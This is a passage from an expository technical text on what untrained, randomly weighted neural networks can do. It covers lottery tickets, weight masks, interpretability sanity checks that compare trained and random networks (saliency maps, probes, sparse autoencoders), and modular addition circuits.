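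For modular addition, the trained tables contain about 400,000 numbers, and the embeddings arranged the tokens in circles, as they do in fully trained models. This arrangement is a large part of the solution, because angles wrap round when added, as sums do in modular addition. The perfect scores therefore do not mean that the random layers could already add. The random layers still contributed something that the tables could not supply alone, since the narrow frozen model failed at the task while a fully trained model of the same width nearly solved it.

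In principle, even the embeddings can stay random. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) proves that a completely random transformer can reproduce the Nadaraya–Watson estimator when given a suitable prompt, which supplies the information about the task. The estimator is a classical method that predicts a weighted average of known answers, with more weight on examples that resemble the new input. Attention also computes weighted averages, which makes the result less surprising.

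### Deleting weights without changing them

The most extreme experiments delete some weights and leave the rest at their random values. A mask marks each weight to keep with a 1 and each weight to delete with a 0. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) first obtained masks by training a network normally and noting which weights ended up large without changing sign. They then returned to the untrained network and kept only those weights.

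Without further training, the masked network reached up to 80% accuracy on MNIST and 24% on CIFAR-10. When Zhou and colleagues also replaced the surviving weights in each layer with a constant of the same sign, the best results rose to 86% and 41%. An untrained network with a random mask stayed at chance, about 10%, on MNIST.

Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, trained the mask directly. Their algorithm gives every weight a score and repeats three steps:

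1. In each layer, keep a fixed percentage of the weights, those with the highest scores, and treat the rest as zero.
2. Run a batch of examples through the remaining network and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each unit's input.
3. Update the score of every weight, including the deleted ones, by s ← s − α · g · z · w.

Here w is the weight, z is the output of the unit where the connection starts, g is the gradient at the unit where it ends, and α is the learning rate. The score rises when the connection would push the receiving unit in a direction that lowers the loss, so a deleted weight can return later.

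On ImageNet, masks that kept 30% of the weights gave the following accuracies. "Equal sizes" means that all weights in a layer have the same size and only their signs are random.

| Network | Method | Weights in use | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | Normal training | 21.8 million | 73.3% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | Normal training | 69 million | 78.1% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | Mask, Gaussian weights | 20.6 million | 67.95% |
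| Wide ResNet-50 | Mask, equal sizes | 20.6 million | 73.3% |
| ResNet-50 | Mask, equal sizes | 7.6 million | 68.6% |

The masked Wide ResNet-50 matched a normally trained network with slightly more weights, but only when its random weights all had the same magnitude. With standard Gaussian weights, it did more than five points worse. The same architecture trained normally did almost five points better than the best mask.

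A similar method works for translation. In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) reused one random set of layer weights throughout a transformer, with a different mask for each layer. With embeddings from a trained model, the network reached 98% of a small trained transformer's score on one translation benchmark and 92% of a larger one's score on another.

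### Why a subset of random numbers is enough

A mask can do so much because sums of random numbers can approximate almost any value. Suppose that a trained network contains the weight 0.37 and the random network contains 0.81, −0.52, 0.10, −0.33 and 0.64. The closest single number is off by 0.27. If we delete the last two numbers, the remaining three add up to 0.39, which is off by 0.02.

Five numbers have 32 subsets, and each additional number doubles the count. The subset sums lie in a fairly narrow range, so the typical gap between neighbouring sums shrinks exponentially as we add numbers. To get within ε of a target by summing a subset, we need a multiple of log(1/ε) random numbers, whereas picking a single number would take about 1/ε of them. If we make the permitted error 1,000 times smaller, picking a single number requires about 1,000 times as many random numbers, while summing a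 subset requires only a fixed number of extra ones.

Pensia, Nagle and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum*, applied this idea to whole networks. To imitate one connection with weight w, they use a group of random ReLU units in an extra layer. ReLU removes negative values, so they write

wx = ReLU(wx) − ReLU(−wx)

and approximate each half with its own subset. Repeating this for every connection doubles the depth. They prove that a random network can, with high probability, imitate any ReLU network of width d and depth l up to an error ε after suitable deletions, if its width is at least a constant times d · log(dl/ε). The tolerated failure probability replaces ε in this formula if it is smaller. The target's weight matrices also must not stretch any input, and the inputs must have bounded length.

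*Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Malach et al., 2020) gave the first proof of this kind, but it required a width of about d⁵l²/ε². For a target with five layers of 100 units and an error of 0.01, that is about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ units, while the newer formula gives about 1,100, ignoring constants in both. Pensia and colleagues also showed that some two-layer targets need a width of at least about d · log(1/ε), so the newer formula leaves little room for improvement.

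### Choosing a mask is learning

In a sense, the random network contains the solution from the start, but by the theorem of Pensia and colleagues it also contains every other function that a network of the target's size can compute, including functions that classify every photograph wrongly. The existence of a good mask is therefore no evidence that random networks favour good functions. The network's accuracy depends on which mask is chosen, and Ramanujan and colleagues choose it by gradient descent on labelled examples, with as many trainable scores as there are weights.

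The random weights are useless for the task without a mask, and a mask can carry a lot of information. Specifying which 30% of 69 million weights to keep takes about 61 million bits. The labels of the roughly 1.28 million training images in ImageNet take only about 13 million bits, so the mask could store them all more than four times.

Zhou and colleagues offer direct evidence that masking acts partly as a crude form of training. They suspected that deleting weights helps because training was already moving most of the deleted weights towards zero. To test this, they used masks from trained networks but froze unwanted weights at their random starting values instead of at zero. Doing this for all the unwanted weights usually made the networks worse, but doing it only for those that had moved away from zero during training made the networks perform as well as, or better than, when all the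 unwanted weights were set to zero.

Unlike ordinary training, masking allows each weight only two values, zero and its random starting value, so a network needs many spare weights to make up for the limited choice. Consistent with this, Ramanujan and colleagues found that the gap between masked and trained networks narrows as networks become wider. Finding the best mask is also computationally hard in general, and the theorems do not guarantee that gradient descent will find a good one.

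### Lottery tickets and rewinding

The original lottery ticket hypothesis is a different claim, because it allows the surviving weights to train. Frankle and Carbin proposed it in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018). According to the hypothesis, a random network contains a small subnetwork, the winning ticket, that can reach the accuracy of the whole network when trained alone from its original starting weights. They searched for winning tickets as follows:

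1. Train the whole network.
2. Delete a share of the weights, choosing those that are smallest after training.
3. Return the remaining weights to their original random values.
4. Train the smaller network, and repeat the last three steps to make it smaller still.

In a plain network trained on MNIST, winning tickets kept the original accuracy until about 2.9% of the weights were left. When the same connections received new random weights, accuracy began to fall with 21.1% of the weights left, so the specific initial weights seemed to matter as well as the pattern of connections.

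Zhou and colleagues found that much of this effect comes from the signs of the starting weights. Replacing the weights with new random values, or giving all the weights in a layer the same size, worked well as long as each weight kept its original sign. Training was less successful when the new weights had arbitrary signs. This suggests that training can easily change the size of a weight in a small network but can less easily move it through zero.

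The hypothesis was harder to confirm in larger networks. Liu and colleagues reported in 2019 that winning tickets had no advantage over new random weights when training used a well-chosen learning rate. Frankle, Carbin and others found that the original procedure failed for deep residual networks on ImageNet. It worked if they used rewinding, which returns the surviving weights to their values from between 0.1% and 7% of the way through training instead of to their initial random values.

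A later experiment, published by Frankle and colleagues in 2020, suggests why the early steps matter. They trained two copies of a subnetwork from the same starting weights, with the examples in different orders, and checked whether the loss stayed low along the straight line between the two sets of final weights. Subnetworks matched the accuracy of the whole network only when the loss stayed low. For small networks on MNIST, it stayed low when the copies started from the random weights, but for larger networks it did so only when they started from weights that had already had some training.

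The hypothesis therefore holds in its original form mainly for small networks. For larger ones, the evidence supports the weaker claim that small trainable subnetworks exist soon after training begins. Chen and colleagues found winning tickets in the language model BERT in 2020, but they started from pretrained weights rather than random ones. The standard procedure also has to train the full network to identify a ticket, so it does not reduce the computation needed for training.

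## Do interpretability methods tell trained networks from random ones?

Random layers keep much of the information in their inputs, and training a small part of a random network can be enough to use it. Some of the structure researchers find inside a trained network may therefore predate training, which is a problem when they are trying to find out what the network has learned.

The baseline claim implies that researchers should also apply their interpretability method to an untrained network with the same architecture. If the results are the same, they are not evidence of learning, but the method may still be right about the random network, which also transforms its inputs and may have structure worth describing. If the results differ, the method is sensitive to the trained weights in some way, but its account of them may still be wrong.

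### Pictures that ignore the network

An early use of this check was on saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered most to an image classifier's decision. The simplest kind shows the gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared maps from trained networks with maps from the same networks after randomising some or all of their weights. It also compared maps from networks trained on correct labels with maps from networks that had memorised shuffled labels.

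Plain gradients passed both tests because the maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at every ReLU on the way back to the image, gave almost the same map however many layers were random. Integrated gradients, which multiplies gradients by the input, had mixed results. The outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers were randomised, but the pattern of positive and negative values no longer matched the original map.

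Multiplying by the input explains part of this. The background of an MNIST digit is zero, so the product is zero there and the digit stands out whatever the gradient is. Adebayo and colleagues also analysed a network that applies one random 3 × 3 filter, then ReLU, then sums the results. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine surrounding units are active. That pattern is the same throughout a uniform area and changes at an edge, so the map traces edges even though the network has learned nothing. Such a map can look convincing because people also expect the edges of an object to matter.

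The test can fail a good method when each photograph contains only one object, because maps of the trained and random networks may both highlight that object. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) therefore used images containing two objects, with networks trained to classify only one of them. Guided backpropagation passed this version, so its failure in the original test depended partly on the images.

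### Probes need two controls

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property of the input from a network's activations. A powerful probe can succeed by memorising, so Hewitt and Liang proposed a control in 2019: train the same probe on random labels as well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives their measure as

selectivity = accuracy on the real property − accuracy on the random labels

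In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes for parity reached at least 99.97% accuracy on the real labels but only 49.8% to 50.2% on shuffled labels, so memorisation cannot explain their success.

High selectivity still doesn't show that training put the information there. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) tested this with a network that generates candidate drug molecules. Linear probes predicted chemical properties of 32,054 molecules from the network's activations, and did almost as well on an untrained copy. The score for drug-likeness was 0.586 with the trained network and 0.581 with the untrained one, and the trained network's largest advantage on any property was 0.036. The untrained network was slightly better for molecular size and weight. The molecule's description and the network's architecture already made the properties easy to predict, so the probes' accuracy was not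 evidence that the network had learned chemistry in training.

A random control can also exaggerate the benefit of pretraining if the random network is fine-tuned at too low a learning rate. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) compares pretrained models of brain recordings with randomly initialised copies. It fine-tunes the random copies at a higher learning rate because they would learn too little at the rate used for the pretrained models.

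### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A probe can only detect properties that researchers have thought of in advance. Sparse autoencoders are popular in mechanistic interpretability because they produce their own list of candidate features. They rest on the superposition hypothesis that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions if only a few are active at a time.

For example, let three features correspond to unit vectors d₁, d₂ and d₃ in a plane, 120° apart. If only the second feature is active, with strength 2, the activation vector is 2d₂. Its dot products with the three unit vectors are −1, 2 and −1, and ReLU turns these into 0, 2 and 0, the correct strengths. If all three features are equally active, their vectors sum to zero and their strength can't be recovered, so the method depends on sparsity.

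In practice, nobody knows the directions, so the autoencoder has to learn them. For an activation vector x, it computes

f(x) = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + … + fₘdₘ

where x̂ is the reconstruction of x and m is usually many times the number of dimensions. Each number fᵢ is the activation of one latent, a hidden unit of the autoencoder. Training adjusts W, b, c and the directions to minimise

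‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + … + fₘ)

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second rewards keeping few latents active. A common alternative drops the second term and keeps only the k largest activations.

An autoencoder may have tens of thousands of latents, too many for people to inspect, so researchers use a language model to describe them. The model reads passages in which a latent is strongly active and writes a short explanation, such as "words about measurement". A language model then uses this explanation to predict where the latent is active. In a version called fuzzing, it reads passages with certain words marked and judges whether the marks show where the latent is active. The score is the probability that it rates a correctly marked passage higher than an incorrectly marked one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

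These scores measure how well a short description predicts a latent's activity. A latent that is active only on the word "small" can get an excellent score, even though a list of words could identify the same occurrences.

### Autoencoders on random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this procedure on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, using five versions of each.

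| Version | Layer weights | Token vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Initial | As they were before training | As they were before training |
| Fully re-randomised | Gaussian, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | Gaussian, in the same way |
| Partly re-randomised | Gaussian, in the same way | Trained |
| Noise control | Trained | A new random vector each time a token occurs |

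They trained separate autoencoders on the activations of different layers, using 100 million tokens of web text. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many latents as the layer had dimensions, and kept 32 active at a time. They then sampled 100 latents from each autoencoder and had a 70-billion-parameter language model explain and score them.

In the largest model, the fuzzing scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed close to chance. The random versions' scores on standard measures of reconstruction were also mostly closer to the trained model's than to the control's. In the smallest models, the random versions scored relatively low, but the gap between random and trained versions narrowed as model size increased. Heap and colleagues also trained autoencoders for some of the models on ten times as much text and got similar results.

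The noise control has fully trained layers but inconsistent token vectors, and it scores near chance. Random layers can score about as well as the trained model when the token vectors are consistent. The scores therefore depend heavily on each token having the same vector whenever it occurs, which needs no training.

The examples fit this explanation, because the latents respond to spelling regardless of meaning. In an untrained model with 6.9 billion weights, one latent responded to the word "trainers", whether it referred to people, medical simulators or running shoes. In a re-randomised version, another responded to "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark.

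To measure this across many latents, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens:

H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

where pₜ is the share of the latent's total activity that falls on token t, within the passages used to explain it. A latent that responds to a single token has an entropy H of zero. With logarithms to base 2, one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained models the entropy rose in later layers, while in random ones it mostly stayed lower and did not rise in this way. Only the trained model had latents that responded to many different tokens and still matched their explanations well.

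So training did make a difference, but the average explanation score did not show it. Heap and colleagues recommend using random networks as a routine control and developing better measures of how abstract a feature is. Entropy is only a rough first measure, since a latent that responds to an arbitrary mixture of words also has high entropy. The noise control had the highest entropy even though it was meaningless. The experiments covered only one family of models, and 100 latents is a tiny sample for the larger ones.

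### Where the structure could come from

Heap and colleagues propose two explanations for why autoencoders work so well on random networks. One is that the input already has sparse structure, which random layers preserve. The other is that random layers add to this structure or even create it.

A simple model shows how the structure could survive. Let z be a long list of feature strengths, most of them close to zero. A matrix D compresses them into a shorter activation vector, with some noise:

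x = Dz + noise

Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + W × noise

which has the same form. The feature directions have changed from the columns of D to the columns of WD, but z is as sparse as before. An autoencoder that could recover the features from x may therefore be able to recover them from Wx too. For a language model, the features could be as simple as which token is present.

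Heap and colleagues compressed three sparse features into two dimensions and passed them through a small random ReLU network. When the inputs were plotted, most points lay along three arms, one for each feature. The outputs had the same arms with fewer points between them, so the random network seemed to have made the data sparser.

A larger experiment used 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time. Heap and colleagues compared this data with featureless Gaussian noise that had the same mean and standard deviation. They trained autoencoders on both kinds of data, before and after passing it through a random two-layer network, and measured how few latents were needed for a given quality of reconstruction. The data with real features allowed much sparser reconstructions than the noise before the random network, but the difference was small afterwards. The random network's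 outputs were fairly sparse for both kinds of data.

This is evidence for the second explanation, and it is a problem for using sparsity as a sign of real features. Word vectors from a standard collection also became easier to reconstruct sparsely after passing through a random network. However, the toy networks have no attention or skip connections, and sparse reconstruction is only an indirect sign of superposition. Heap and colleagues leave open which explanation matters more in a transformer.

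### Tests that do separate them

Earlier studies had found clear differences between trained and random networks. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained autoencoders on a one-layer language model, then did the same after shuffling the entries of each weight matrix. Many features from the shuffled model responded to a single token, while others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts such as computer code. Bricken and colleagues could not find sensible interpretations for the latter. According to Heap and colleagues, automatic scores also separated the two models, which agrees with their own results for the smallest Pythia models.

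*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used small transformers trained on records of chess and Othello games. The records list only the moves, but there is a known set of facts about the board that a good autoencoder might find, such as "there is a knight on f3". The first measure, coverage, picks the latent that best detects each fact and averages how well these latents detect their facts. The second is how accurately a simple rule can reconstruct the whole board from latents that indicate some fact with at least 95% precision. Both run from 0 to 1, and the table gives the best result for each method.

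| Method | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, random network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe, trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Heap and colleagues reply that board games differ from language, where meaningful concepts tend to be rare and therefore sparse. The choice of measure may matter at least as much as this difference. The position of a piece depends on many earlier moves, so a latent that only identifies the current token cannot show the state of the board. It is much harder for a random network to score well on a measure that requires information no single token contains.

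Random networks also did badly in *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), which looks for features in the individual dimensions of a transformer's activations, without an autoencoder. For three models with four to seven billion weights, average scores were 0.76 to 0.84 after training and 0.60 to 0.68 with random weights. None of the 175 candidate features reached the 0.75 threshold in the random versions of Qwen and Gemma, but 11 did in the random version of Mistral. The paper attributes the remaining signal to similarities between token vectors that survive random projection, which is close to the first explanation Heap and colleagues gave. It used one random draw of the weights per model.

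### Does intervening on a network settle the matter?

Defenders of sparse autoencoders can accept all of this and argue that the scores are at fault. An explanation score concerns when a latent is active, but mechanistic interpretability also studies what the network does with that latent. Heap and colleagues do not claim that autoencoders find nothing learned in trained models.

Bricken and colleagues tested whether an autoencoder's features reflect the model, and not just the data, by changing the features' values. When they switched off a feature that responds to DNA sequences, the model became worse at predicting the text that followed. When they held a feature at a high value, the model generated text that matched the feature's interpretation. The autoencoder is trained without information from the later parts of the network, so sensible effects on the output are evidence that the features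 reflect the model.

They also replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, which preserved 79% of the reduction in loss that the layer provides. This test has no meaningful equivalent for a random network, because a random network predicts text very badly with or without the replacement.

Good results from interventions do not prove that an autoencoder has found the network's own features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained network but fixed part of the autoencoder at random values, either the latents' directions or the encoder weights that determine when latents are active. In a milder version, the directions could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values.

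The causal editing test involved changing latents to make the language model Gemma 2 treat Paris as a city in Japan, for example, without changing its other answers about Paris. Each column below gives the scores for one of two standard types of autoencoder, and the ranges cover different levels of sparsity.

| Random part of the autoencoder | Reconstruction | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
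| Directions, with limited movement | 0.79 | up to 0.78 |
| Directions, fixed | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Encoder, fixed | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The version with limited movement also had an average explanation score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for ordinary training. This is less damaging than it looks, because the limit still allows a good deal of learning. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting value can reach a cosine of 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to that starting value. For comparison, two unrelated random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The versions with fixed parts are a stricter control, and they did clearly worse on both measures in the table.

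An editing score of about 0.6 is surprisingly high for entirely random directions. This may be partly because the editing test trains a mask to choose which latents to change. With 73,728 latents available, training can probably find a useful combination even if no single latent corresponds to anything in the network. Choosing latents this way is a form of learning, as is training a mask to choose which random weights to delete.

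Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial data built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When all features were equally common, one standard type of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only three of the features, counting a cosine similarity above 0.8 as a success. Another type, which caps the number of active latents, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, even this type recovered only 43%. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features.

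One way around this is to build a language model whose units are known in advance. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small model on children's stories and allowed only a few neurons to be active at a time, which pushes each neuron to specialise. They tested which methods could recover these neurons. The features found by a transcoder, which learns to imitate how a layer turns inputs into outputs, had a 52.6% higher cosine similarity to the neurons than those found by a sparse autoencoder trained only on the outputs. However, the case for treating the neurons as the true features rests partly on how well they score on automatic explanations.

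## What can random-network theory and mechanistic interpretability each explain?

Random-network theory and mechanistic interpretability study different objects, so they also ask different questions and need different tests.

| | Random-network theory | Mechanistic interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Object | All networks of one type, weighted by how likely a random draw is to produce them | One trained network |
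| Typical question | What is a network like this likely to learn? | What did this network learn, and how does it compute its answers? |
| Typical test | Predict a statistic before training, then train many networks | Change one part of the network and check the effect on the output |

The depth scale of Schoenholz and colleagues predicts which networks will train, but it is the same whether the task is to recognise digits or birds. Bricken and colleagues changed a model's text by holding one feature at a high value, but their experiment does not show why training produced that feature, or whether a different random initialisation would have produced it too. Modular addition is a good task for comparing the two approaches because researchers know how trained networks do it and a good deal about how the mechanism develops.

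### How a small transformer adds

Modular addition keeps only the remainder when a sum is divided by a fixed number p, so 3 + 6 gives 2 when p = 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on this task with p = 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible input pairs. The network soon fitted these pairs perfectly, but it solved the remaining ones only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

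By studying the weights, Nanda and colleagues found that the network places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. For 3 + 6 with p = 7, one step around the circle is 360°/7, or about 51.4°, and the calculation runs as follows:

1. The embedding table turns each number into the cosine and sine of its angle. The number 3 is at A = 154.3°, with cosine −0.90 and sine 0.43. The number 6 is at B = 308.6°, with cosine 0.62 and sine −0.78.
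2. The attention and feed-forward layers combine these values using cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B and sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B. The results are −0.22 and 0.97, the cosine and sine of 102.9°, which is two steps around the circle. The full turn has dropped out, just as taking the remainder requires.
3. For each possible answer c, at angle C, the output layer computes the score cos(A + B − C), which is highest when c is correct.
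4. The network does the same on other circles, where each step covers k times the angle, and adds up the scores. The number k is the frequency of the circle.

| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Score, frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Score, frequency 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
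| Total | −0.50 | −0.50 | 3.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

With one frequency, the correct answer leads by 0.38, and with all three it leads by 3.5. For p = 113, the lead from a single frequency would be only about 0.0015, so the network needs several, and it used five of the 56 available.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by intervening on the network, and their results are among the most complete evidence for a circuit. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. Deleting the ten directions in the feed-forward layer's activations that carry the sines and cosines of the five frequencies raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

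However, researchers can easily miss a circuit if they look for it in the wrong terms. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that networks trained on modular multiplication turn it into addition, although they had seemed to use nearly all frequencies, which suggested a messier algorithm. Modulo 7, for example, every number except 0 is a power of 3. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, adding the exponents gives their product, 3⁵, which is 5. When the numbers are ordered by exponent, the embeddings again contain only a few frequencies.

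Circuits may also differ from one network to another. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier studies found every available frequency in one-layer MLPs but far fewer in one-layer transformers, and different training settings led to different circuits.

### What the random start determines

A random embedding table contains all frequencies at roughly equal strength. On average over random draws, no theory of the starting state could have picked out the five frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found. If we rename every number t as the remainder of 14t, sums still work, because 14a + 14b = 14(a + b), but the circle with frequency 1 becomes the circle with frequency 14. A random table is equally likely before and after the renaming, so every frequency has the same chance of ending up in the trained network.

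The particular draw of initial weights is more informative. In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained small networks in which three to five frequencies typically survived. They started many runs from the same embedding table but varied the other initial weights and the training data. The correlation between a frequency's initial strength and its rate of survival was 0.85. When they made one frequency much stronger than the rest, it nearly always survived, so initial strength affects the outcome.

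A frequency's initial strength does not fully determine whether it survives, though. When Ding and colleagues reduced all but two frequencies to almost nothing, training sometimes revived one of the weakened frequencies. A classifier that used each frequency's initial strength and its change during the first few training steps predicted survival with 83.8% accuracy. But if four of 29 frequencies survive, predicting that none will is correct 86% of the time, so the classifier's accuracy means little unless the sample contained similar numbers of survivors and non-survivors.

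He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, offer a more exact theory for single neurons. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 512 ReLU units on all 529 pairs for p = 23. At the start, each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are a mixture of all 11 frequencies, and after training only one frequency remains in each neuron. For each frequency, let φ be the phase of the wave in the incoming weights and ψ the phase of the wave in the outgoing weights. The misalignment is

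D = 2φ − ψ

and the wave grows at a rate proportional to cos D, while D itself moves towards zero. The frequency that starts with the largest waves and the smallest misalignment comes to dominate the neuron.

A small lead is enough because growth speeds up as the waves get larger. The analysis by He and colleagues uses a squared activation instead of ReLU, so an aligned wave grows at a rate roughly proportional to the square of its size. Under that rule, by the time a wave that starts at 1.1 reaches 100, one that starts at 1 has reached only about 10. Their proof covers small initial weights and the early part of training.

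They also calculated the combined output of all the neurons, assuming the neurons cover every frequency and phase evenly. For inputs x and y, the correct answer scores highest, but 2x and 2y also have smaller peaks. For 3 + 6 with p = 7, the scores are proportional to 2.5 for the correct answer 2, 0.75 for the wrong answers 5 and 6, and −1 for the rest. The simple circle algorithm doesn't produce these smaller peaks, so the calculation refines the account that came from inspecting trained networks.

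These predictions depend on both the random starting weights and the gradients, and the gradients depend on the task. If the answers in the addition table were random, the same starting weights would give different gradients, and we would have no reason to expect circles. Training settings also matter, since the networks that Nanda and colleagues trained never generalised on this task without weight decay or another form of regularisation.

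The prior over functions could have helped even less, because a network that adds angles and one that has memorised all 12,769 answers compute the same function. A preference for simple functions might make modular addition more likely than other functions that fit the training pairs, but the probability of a function cannot distinguish between two networks that compute it.

Interpretability also struggled with prediction. Nanda and colleagues tracked the five frequencies back through training. The network first memorised the training pairs, then gradually built the circuit between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data. Test accuracy jumped only afterwards, while weight decay was removing the memorised answers. This explains why the jump seemed sudden, but they needed the finished network to know which frequencies to track, and they could not predict when the jump would come.

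### Physics and biology

Simon and colleagues compare mechanistic interpretability to biology and call their own physics-like theory of training "learning mechanics". It would predict measurable quantities, such as the loss, from the architecture, data, objective and learning rule. Random initialisation is only one part of the learning rule, so a theory of untrained networks would describe the network before training but not how training changes it.

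They expect each field to help the other. Theorists could examine assumptions that interpretability researchers often make without proof, such as that features correspond to directions in activation space, or that a circuit occupies an identifiable part of the network. Theory could also explain how circuits develop, much as evolution explains the anatomy that biologists find. Interpretability gives theorists well-defined phenomena to explain, such as the circular representations in networks trained on modular addition, which have already prompted several theoretical papers.

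In an interview published by Imbue, an AI company that funds his research, Jamie Simon says it would be very difficult to explain cognition from quantum physics alone, but impossible to explain why neurons fire without atomic physics. The comparison is reasonable but limited, because biologists discovered a great deal before they had atomic physics. Similarly, Nanda and colleagues found their circuit without a full theory of how training produces it.

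Modular addition is also an unusually favourable case because it has an exact formula. Simon and colleagues point out that nobody can write a formula for telling dogs from cats from the pixels of a photograph. They accept that a quantitative theory will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own. Their proposal to combine the two approaches is sensible, but its clearest successes so far involve tasks that people can already describe mathematically.

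### Which phenomena deserve an explanation?

In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) argue that even a correct explanation of grokking, lottery tickets or double descent (in which test error falls, rises and then falls again as a network grows) may have little value. They regard all three as edge cases that rarely matter in practice. Grokking, for example, appears mainly on small algorithmic datasets, and researchers who produced it on other kinds of data did so by greatly enlarging the initial weights.

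Jeffares and van der Schaar distinguish narrow hypotheses, which fit one phenomenon after the fact, from broad theories that also make predictions elsewhere. To parody the narrow kind, they show that the count of primes among a network's rounded weights tracks test performance in examples of both grokking and double descent, although this pattern is useless. They also note that a record of every weight, activation and gradient could be used to predict everything a network does, but nobody would learn a general principle from it.

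This criticism applies to both approaches. In mechanistic interpretability, the specific frequencies that one transformer used (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) are of little interest in themselves. A more useful finding is that steady internal progress can precede a sudden jump in accuracy. Jeffares and van der Schaar credit research on grokking with encouraging better measures of progress. In random-network theory, the rules for transferring learning rates from small models to large ones are useful well beyond the setting that produced them. Lottery tickets have been less useful in practice, and Jonathan Frankle, who first proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis, said in 2023 that he no longer thought people should research them.

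Jeffares and van der Schaar argue that researchers can predict better than chance which explanations will turn out to be useful, though they admit that such judgements are partly subjective. Their standard seems reasonable for deciding what to study next, but it should not count against modular addition as a test case, because interpretability methods need some tasks for which researchers can check the answer.

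### Estimating an average without running the network

Random-network theory usually fixes an input and averages over possible weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) instead fixes the weights of one random network and averages over inputs. ARC's method for estimating a network's average output without running the network comes from this research.

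The three-unit network worked out by hand at the start of this subject shows the difference. Averaged over random draws of the weights, its output is zero for any input, because the outgoing weights are as likely to be negative as positive. Now keep the weights from that example and let the two inputs be independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Each hidden unit receives a Gaussian signal whose standard deviation is the length of its incoming weight vector. After ReLU, the mean is that length divided by √(2π), so

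average output = (0.6 × 1.300 − 0.5 × 0.854 + 1.1 × 0.806)/√(2π) ≈ 0.49

Estimating this average from random inputs, with a typical error of 0.01, would take about 3,400 runs of the network.

The shortcut is exact only for one hidden layer, because signals are no longer Gaussian after ReLU. Wu and colleagues therefore describe the signals in each layer by their cumulants. The first cumulants are the means, and the second are the variances and covariances. Third and higher cumulants measure how far a distribution departs from a Gaussian, for which they are all zero. The definition splits the average of a product, written E, into all possible groupings:

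E[XY] = κ(X)κ(Y) + κ(X, Y)

E[XYZ] = κ(X)κ(Y)κ(Z) + κ(X)κ(Y, Z) + κ(Y)κ(X, Z) + κ(Z)κ(X, Y) + κ(X, Y, Z)

κ(X, Y, Z) is the part of the average of XYZ that the means and covariances do not account for. For example, if X and Y are independent coin tosses worth +1 or −1 and Z = XY, then all the means and covariances are zero, but κ(X, Y, Z) is 1.

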